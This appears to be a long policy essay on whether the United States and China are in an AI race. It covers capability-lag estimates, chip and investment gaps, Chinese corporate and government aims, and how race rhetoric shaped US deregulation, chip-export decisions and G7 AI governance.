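| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking (AISI, in Clark) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
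| Best open-weight model and closed models, hacking (Mantell and Stewart) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The comparisons of open-weight with closed models are a reasonable guide to China's position, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The estimates vary partly because they define the lag differently. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. One can measure the lag from the next better American model, from the next worse one, or from a smooth line drawn through all of them. In October, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with a score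 of 162, so its lag was six to seven months.

The gap also tends to look larger on long, difficult tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, and Kimi K3 turned none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

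News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cited Bloomberg Intelligence for its 6 percent figure, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. These numbers come from different rankings and do not convert into months. They can also mislead, because a model that gets 97 percent on an exam makes three times as many mistakes as one that gets 99.

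It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. AISI's mid-2026 figure was an improvement for China on the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has set a new record on Epoch's general index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

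All of these comparisons use released models, and nobody outside the companies knows how the unreleased ones compare. On the public evidence, the United States leads by four to eight months, which leaves little time for the kind of slowdown Amodei proposes.

### Chips and money

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI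 data centres. It estimates that the site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and forecasts that it will remain far behind until at least 2028.

The difference in private investment is larger still. The Stanford figures reported by The Next Web are $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But private investment is a poor measure of China's spending, because the state pays for so much of it. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that China's industry ministry has a target for national computing capacity backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years, or about $106 billion a year. These figures do not measure the same thing as the Stanford ones, but they suggest that the real ratio is well below 23 to 1.

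Chinese companies can be only months behind with so few chips because following is cheaper than leading and because they have had to use chips more economically. A company that knows a technique works does not have to pay for all the experiments that failed, and it can learn from published research or from a rival's model through distillation. Being close behind is therefore weak evidence that China could take the lead, since a company in front has nobody to follow. Because Chinese companies can follow American ones, American companies that speed up also speed up their Chinese rivals to some extent.

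### What Chinese companies want

At least some Chinese companies want to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese journalist Lily Yu in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. He wanted Chinese firms to attempt "hardcore innovation" instead of copying American inventions and selling them. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, went further and described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Chinese and American executives both have reasons to talk this way, since they need to attract engineers and investors, but it would be odd to take such statements seriously from OpenAI and dismiss them from Alibaba.

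Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, believes that other companies would carry on even if he sabotaged his own company's model, so he writes in a September 2026 blog post, in Zhang's translation, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He expects society to end up either communist or like *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city that corporations dominate. In the second case, a tiny minority would have the best AI and everyone else would make do with a feeble version.

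The Korean journalist Park (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, quotes the line that made Liu's post notorious, in which Liu wrote, admitting some exaggeration, that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post had more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then added that he had not set out to write about how unlikeable Anthropic was, and that these were only his own opinions.

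The competitors in Liu's post are companies, although the Hitler comparison sounds like a declaration of national rivalry. He never suggests that his government told him to hurry, and he breaks off his description of the communist future because he worries about the censors. The post is good evidence that an engineer can feel trapped in a race he dislikes, but it is not evidence of a state plan.

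### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese policy documents are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines aim for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with year-old models. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also call for carrying out AI Plus in all areas.

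Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want a general-purpose technology that will "turbocharge" many industries and services, from manufacturing to drug discovery, and are working on every layer of it, from chips to applications. But he also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

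If Chan is right, the two countries are partly competing for different things, and the United States could have the best model and still lose the contest that China cares about. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length a letter in which the writer Dan Wang makes this point. Wang thinks the United States also needs more electricity, more factories and companies that know how to use AI. Otherwise, China may do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. He doubts that superintelligence would give an American company a lasting monopoly, because Chinese companies would be well placed to follow, as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb.

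Drawing on this sort of evidence, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more broadly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence is largely American. He saw little sign of China's leaders pursuing superintelligence, and warned that Americans who act on the idea could bring the race about. He had been slightly more accommodating in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), where he and Stephen Cave accepted that race talk partly reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI.

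Ó hÉigeartaigh could be wrong about China even if it has no secret plan for superintelligence. Chinese companies might get close to it without any instructions, and the Party could then take control of their work. Its leaders could also change their minds quickly if they came to believe that AGI was near. The chips and data centres they are building for AI Plus would also be useful for developing AGI, as would the 9,800 exaFLOPS of capacity (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second) that Hart says the ministry wants by 2030. A secret plan is also possible, since governments do not always publish their most important ones.

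This is a serious reply, and it gives the United States a reason to watch Chinese companies and to worry about what the Party might do later, but it does not show that the Party is directing a push for superintelligence now. Such a push would need an enormous number of chips, and China has few to spare, so its government would probably concentrate them in one or two projects, as the United States did with uranium in the Manhattan Project. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) instead describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese AI developers, compared with three American champions. The Chinese developers compete with one another for the same chips.

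China could still be running a hidden programme, perhaps with chips scattered across many sites or a better algorithm. But the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and the ones researchers have found in China are small by American standards.

### How Chinese commentators describe it

Chinese state media mostly present the race as an American obsession. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper that urged Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) responded that the company should have called for dialogue. After Amodei's September essay, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed his remarks on China to commercial motives and quoted an expert who called them "hostile" and "groundless".

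In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper known for its nationalism. Xin thinks Americans are putting the containment of China ahead of safety because they worry that China will catch up if they slow down. He warns that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules. Critics of the race framing outside China say much the same.

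State media show what the Party wants people to hear, which may not be what it believes, and their message is not entirely consistent. Less than a month later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) celebrated a gap of around 3 percent as the lowest on record. The newspaper evidently expected its readers to care who was ahead. Chinese officials may also be less relaxed in private. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that China was championing open AI in public while fearing one closed American model that it could not use.

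### Does each side speed up because of the other?

Mythos also prompted the clearest example of one side reacting to the other. Yang, Liu and Osawa report in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* that the model alarmed DeepSeek so much that the company set out to raise $7.4 billion. Export controls have prompted a similar reaction in hardware. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre.

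Americans have reacted to China as well. Liu and Widder recall that within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In September 2026, when asked about slowing AI down, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

These examples show that the rivalry affects decisions, but not how much slower either country would be without it. If China dropped out, American companies would still compete with one another, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would without the United States. DeepSeek might have raised the same money in response to a Chinese model as good as Mythos. So far Americans seem to treat China more as a reason not to slow down than as a reason to go faster. Trump used it that way, and Amodei, who wants to slow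 down, uses the Chinese threat to set a limit on how much.

### How an imagined race can become a real one

*Mainframes* (2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is one of the few attempts to measure how common race talk is in discussion of AI. It used more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, mainly because people were writing more about AI in general, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The study predates ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek's rise, so the proportions may be very different now. Holland Michel (2023), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, listed the idea of a race among states as one of several assumptions that had become entrenched in AI policy despite growing evidence against them.

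A frame can change policy without being universal, as the missile gap of the late 1950s shows. Khrushchev's boasts and the US Air Force's high estimates had persuaded many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap, but the American build-up continued. The Soviet Union responded by building as fast as it could, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, a lead many Americans had wrongly believed it held in 1960. Its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was another motive, so the American build-up was probably not the only cause.

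In the 1950s Americans got the Soviet numbers wrong because they could not see most of the Soviet Union. The numbers on Chinese AI are fairly good, because anyone can download and test China's best open-weight models, and satellites can photograph its data centres. By those measures, China is close behind in models and far behind in chips. Americans may instead be wrong about China's intentions, which are much harder to check.

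Acting on that mistake could still make it come true. If Washington assumes that Beijing is directing a drive for superintelligence, it will restrict chips, keep its best models away from Chinese users and treat a slowdown as surrender. Chinese leaders who had cared mainly about factories and hospitals would then have good reason to think the United States was seeking a decisive advantage over them. They might sensibly respond by taking scarce chips from dozens of competing companies and giving them to one secret project. Something like the first part of this has already happened with hardware, where controls meant to hold China back have strengthened its determination to make its own chips. As far as anyone can tell, China has not started such a secret project. If it did, Americans who already believed in the race would take the project as proof that they had been right, and it would be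 very hard to show them that their own policies had helped cause it.

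## How has the race framing shaped policy in Washington?

People in Washington usually bring up the race with China to argue for a particular policy, such as repealing a rule, funding research or approving a sale. In 2025 they did so most often to avoid regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each month gained in the race does more for national security than safety rules would, so a country should win first and regulate later.

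Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it, leaving aside whether there is a race. He thinks deregulation could serve it only if the resulting lead would last, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first would add more to a country's security than rushing would take away.

### Would deregulation buy a lasting lead?

Abiri's evidence on the American lead is mostly about how fast it shrank. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025. China narrowed the gap despite having far less money and computing power, because researchers change jobs, companies publish models, and it keeps getting cheaper to reach a given level of performance.

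The American lead is short, as Abiri says, even if it is four to eight months, but what follows from that is less clear. So short a lead hardly justifies giving up safety rules, unless the first superintelligence would give its owner a permanent advantage. In that case, a slow approval process could use up the months that mattered. Abiri says his reasoning holds whether AGI arrives in five years, in fifty or never, but this part of it depends on whether and when AGI arrives.

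He also argues that good rules can speed companies up. Firms that tested financial products under the supervision of Britain's regulator were authorised 40 percent faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These figures show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but not that it is faster than requiring no permission at all, which is what the deregulators want. He offers another figure as early evidence from AI-specific regulation, but it comes from a survey of investors about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

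Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies release chatbots to the public, and Abiri cites a report that Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval. That delay contradicts the assumption of some Americans that only their own side would let safety rules slow its companies. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's AI order had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. China had in fact been doing so for more than a year, although it had also dropped a stricter licensing scheme from its draft rules. Abiri reads that as a milder case of sacrificing regulation to compete.

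Abiri expects unregulated AI to help with cyberattacks and propaganda first and biological weapons later, and eventually to escape human control. Much of the harm would fall on the country that deregulated. This is a convincing argument for rules such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which protect Americans whatever China does, but a less convincing one for paperwork that delays a model without making it safer. Policymakers in Washington have debated both kinds of rule together as "regulation".

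### "Winning the AI Race"

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

Cruz's opening statement, reproduced in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), began with China but drew nearly all its evidence from Europe. Cruz said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed almost all of the difference to technology and shale gas, and blamed Europe's rules for its weakness in technology. The comparison doesn't show that American regulation would help China win, since China regulates chatbots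 more strictly than the United States does, though it may be a fair criticism of Europe.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senators that it would be "disastrous" to make developers get their systems vetted before release. Two years earlier, at another Senate hearing, he had welcomed regulation. The rivalry with China can explain only part of this change. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had made the race look closer, but the United States was already restricting chip exports to China when Altman first testified. The country also had a new president, who disliked AI regulation.

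The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted to "win against China", and concluded that the country needed more public research, more electricians, more chip factories and technical standards from the federal agency NIST. She asked the four executives at the hearing whether NIST's standards were necessary. Three said yes, and Altman said no, though he thought they could help (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Each speaker at the hearing found that the race supported what they already wanted, and none had to give up a policy because of it.

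The companies had made similar arguments in writing two months earlier. In the submissions that Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030," proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and complained about the burden of state laws. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also supported American "dominance," but wanted the government to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly.

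### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American companies to compete with China, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and that Sacks and his White House colleague Michael Kratsios backed it.

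Senators softened the ban so that states could still regulate AI but would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure if they did. This did not satisfy opponents, who included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Parents whose children had died after online harm lobbied against the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's country musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Cruz offered her a five-year version with exemptions for both, but the deal collapsed overnight, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

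Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, then blamed its defeat on those he said had hated it, including a teachers' union leader, California's governor and China. He did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed it. Cantwell, who had opposed the moratorium, appealed to the race too. She said the vote would let Congress work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

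The ban came closer to surviving than the final vote suggests. Hours earlier it had looked as if it might pass, and once the compromise collapsed, senators had little reason to publicly support a ban that was going to fail. Still, the largest technology companies, the White House's advisers and a powerful committee chairman had all argued that the ban would help the country compete with China, and they lost because of worries about children and states' rights.

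### A plan for global dominance

Three weeks later the administration published *Winning the Race*, its national plan for AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* summarises it as a roadmap for winning "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan's introduction calls on Americans to win this race as they won the space race (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025).

Many of the measures fit Abiri's description. AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes instructions to find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI, reconsider the previous administration's consumer protection cases, and limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. But the administration also wanted to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI. It wanted location tracking in chips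 to stop smugglers from taking them to rival countries. Laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on trust.

Other measures had little to do with China. The plan called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. An official might want this for political reasons, but it is hard to see how it would help America build better AI than China. The plan presented ordinary deregulation, some real safety work and a few items from domestic political disputes as ways to win a race.

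### One week in December

On 8 December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the government would take a 25 percent cut in return. The H200 was more powerful than the chips the United States had been letting China buy, though it was not Nvidia's best.

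Supporters and opponents of the chip sales to China both said they wanted the United States to win the AI race. Trump promised to "keep America's lead in AI", and officials described the decision as a compromise between a total ban, which might help the Chinese chip designer Huawei, and selling Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Sacks argued that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Michael West Media's *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* reports his view and that of Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, who called the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips "a delusion". In *Reed and Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, from Senator Reed's office, eight senators demanded that Trump recommit to "preserving American dominance in AI". The House committee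 on China objected that the chips would help a country far behind in the hardware that "power[s] the AI race", Fox Business reported in *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'*.

Sacks and his opponents were talking about different races. Sacks was worried about which country's chips the world would buy, while his opponents were worried about which country would have the computing power to train the best models. Selling chips to China helps the United States in the first race and hurts it in the second, so calling AI a race could not settle the policy without deciding which race mattered more. The 25 percent charge is difficult to justify on either view. A fee would not make the sales safe if they endangered the country, and it would make them less effective if they were keeping Huawei out of the market.

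Three days after the H200 decision, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". It also limits federal money, including broadband money, for states that do not comply with a proposed national framework, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate had refused to approve much the same penalty in July. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the states kept their laws but had to weigh them against the money.

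The next day Sacks, citing news reports, said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips (Bloomberg, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). If China bought few of the chips, the sales would do little to hold back Huawei, and they would not do the damage the senators feared. Within one week the administration had told states that their rules might make America lose the race and had offered China better chips.

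### How much speed do safety rules cost?

Scott Alexander, whose Plan C Buterin attacks, had compared these two policies just before the decision in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and that America should win it, then estimates what safety rules would cost.

Alexander looks mainly at laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and he allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more,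 so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for the requirements likely to come next, such as outside audits.

Alexander says America has ten times as much computing power as China. If safety rules made training 2 percent more expensive, that advantage would fall to 9.8 times. Chip exports would matter far more. He cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large-scale sales of advanced chips to China could cut the advantage in newly added computing power to 1.7 times.

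These ratios are easier to judge as time. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, his figures imply the following losses:

| Policy | US advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10 times falls to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 10 times falls to 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
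| Large-scale sales of advanced chips | 10 times falls to 1.7 | 9 to 18 months |

The last row comes from a forecast about an earlier proposal, so it overstates the effect of the H200 sales, especially if China did not want the chips. But the rules would have to cost dozens of times what Alexander thinks to do comparable damage.

Strange Loop Canon's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of these points but rejects the conclusion. Its main objection is that compliance slows down more of an organisation than the staff who handle it. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but waiting for lawyers slows the rest as well. Rules also tend to accumulate, and they may put off talented young researchers who dislike paperwork. If AI begins to improve itself during a close race, even a month's delay could matter.

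This is a reasonable worry, though Alexander had already raised his estimate tenfold to allow for complexity and delay. Neither writer has measurements of how much existing AI laws slow a frontier company. The delay surely also depends on the law. A requirement to publish a safety policy doesn't have to delay a training run, but a regulator who must approve every model could delay each one for months.

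Alexander himself thinks some rules could hurt America in the race. A 2024 Colorado law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to check for discrimination every year and to tell the people affected. He thinks these requirements could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI, and he expects China to be strongest in putting AI to use. The ban that the Senate rejected would have covered laws like this one and laws like SB 53, although the argument about China is much stronger against the Colorado law.

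He also suggests that safety rules might help America compete. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A modest rule that prevented an accident might also prevent the much harsher rule that would have followed the accident. These benefits are plausible but no easier to measure than the delays.

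### Safety limits in an earlier arms race

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have used the supposed arms race with China to justify looser safety standards for military AI. They object that Americans developed their methods for setting limits on technological risk during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped pioneer these methods. He proposed a maximum risk for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly what people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risks and elected governments should decide which to accept.

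The example of nuclear power shows that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still set strict limits, but the record on nuclear weapons is worse. Abiri quotes a 2017 study by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, which found that the leaders of the nuclear programme ran tests without knowing how these would affect the atmosphere, because they were more afraid of falling behind. Rivalry seems to have weakened safety most where the two countries competed directly. If the same is true of AI, the pressure on safety will be greatest for military systems and the most capable models, and much smaller for the chatbots and hiring software that many state laws cover.

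### Controls at home

In 2026 the administration began to control the most capable models. Trump's June executive order set out a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

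A year earlier, Altman had told a sympathetic Senate committee that vetting before release would be disastrous. Now an administration that had promised to free companies from red tape was doing something close to such vetting, without a new law. Both policies come from the belief that AI will decide which country dominates. That belief gives officials a reason to help companies build AI faster and a reason to control who gets it. To control access, the Commerce Department used a tool designed to keep technology away from foreign rivals.

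A model that waited the full 30 days would face a delay at least five times as long as the one in Alexander's estimate, equal to an eighth to a quarter of an American lead of four to eight months. This probably overstates the effect on the race, since a company can train its next model while officials test the last one. But the administration accepted a risk of delay that its allies had called unacceptable when it came from state legislatures.

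It also gave companies less certainty than a law would have. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Abiri argues that companies can move faster under clear rules and fixed deadlines than under unpredictable enforcement. His argument is stronger against this arrangement than against having no rules at all, and a company whose models can become unavailable for 19 days has good reason to accept it.

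In September, Trump answered a question about slowing AI development by pointing to America's lead over China. That month Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, called this sort of argument a "self-serving con". Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He notes that many of the loudest supporters of faster development would profit from it, and argues that an administration truly afraid of China would not sell it chips.

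The chip sales show that the administration was inconsistent, but not that it was lying. Sacks had a theory of how the sales would help America, and he could have believed it sincerely even if it was mistaken. Similarly, Nvidia's financial interest in selling chips is a reason to check its claims carefully, but the claims could still be true.

On 29 September, a week after Hyams's article, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Trump could accept these measures while rejecting a slowdown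 because auditors and safety teams need not slow companies much. But companies have the least reason to keep voluntary commitments when doing so would set them back. If an auditor found a problem that would take six months to fix, the company would still have the same competitors, and the government might still have the same worry about China.

### What Americans say about speed

Most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety, at least when asked in general terms. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, so the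 group had no obvious reason to want this result.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) asked about the pace of AI without presenting a trade-off. Sixty-four percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly.

These polls make the Senate's vote less surprising. However, someone who wants safety rules may still dislike the idea of China overtaking the United States, and neither poll shows how many people would keep the rules if they led to that outcome. Politicians who invoke the race are asking voters to make that choice. The Gallup question implies that safety rules would sacrifice less of the American lead than these politicians claim, while a question that assumed the rules would let China win would imply a greater sacrifice than Alexander's figures suggest.

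### Cause or excuse?

Biden and Trump used the race framing to support nearly opposite policies, which is the best evidence that the framing does not determine policy. In his farewell address, Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and Abiri notes that he called for safeguards in the same speech. His administration put new duties on AI developers and restricted chip sales to China. Trump's administration removed many of those duties and approved the sale to China of a chip that Biden's restrictions had blocked.

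Companies also used the argument before the current race over frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook wanted to avoid a break-up, and competition with China was a respectable reason to give. The deregulation of 2025 likewise suited most of the large AI companies and a Republican Party that already disliked regulation. Much of it would probably have happened without the argument about China, though perhaps with less support from Democrats.

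Chip controls are harder to explain as a favour to industry. In 2025 the government imposed new restrictions that Nvidia expected to cost it $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. Fear of China's military and its AI programme evidently persuaded officials to act against the interests of one of America's most valuable companies. Nvidia later got the restrictions partly relaxed, but it had to argue that its sales would help America beat China. The race framing limited which arguments either side could use, though it did not decide who won the dispute.

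The race framing may have had its largest effect on proposals to slow down AI development. By the autumn of 2026, part of the industry, including Amodei, was asking for limits, so Trump was not simply giving the industry what it wanted when he responded by citing America's lead over China. He had opposed AI regulation since his first week back in office, and might have refused even if China had been years behind. But he would have needed a different public argument, one that could persuade a country where most people already think AI is moving too fast.

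## What has the framing done at the G7, the AI summits and the United Nations?

A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to refuse any international rule that might slow it down. Critics of the race framing say this has weakened the forums where governments try to manage AI's risks together. The main ones are the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the European Union; the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023; and the United Nations. The United States has become much less willing to accept common rules since 2025, but the record of which countries signed which agreements suggests that rivalry with China is only one of the reasons.

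### From Charlevoix to Kananaskis

In June 2018, at Charlevoix in Quebec, the G7's leaders adopted a common vision for AI. They promised to put people first, encourage businesses to use AI, retrain workers and protect privacy. Canada and France then proposed an expert body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States was the only G7 member to hold out, because officials in Trump's first administration feared the body would lead to heavy regulation.

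The American government had resisted joining the Global Partnership on AI, but it changed its mind in May 2020 because of rivalry with China. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. The partnership began work the next month with 15 members, not including China. It could only advise, so American membership placed no obligations on American companies.

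The G7 became more ambitious after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October its leaders published a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI. Under the code, which has 11 parts, developers should test their models before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect the models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. They should also invest in safety research, help write technical standards and respect personal data and copyright.

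The code is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations published the first answers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NEC. Anyone can compare the answers, but no regulator checks them.

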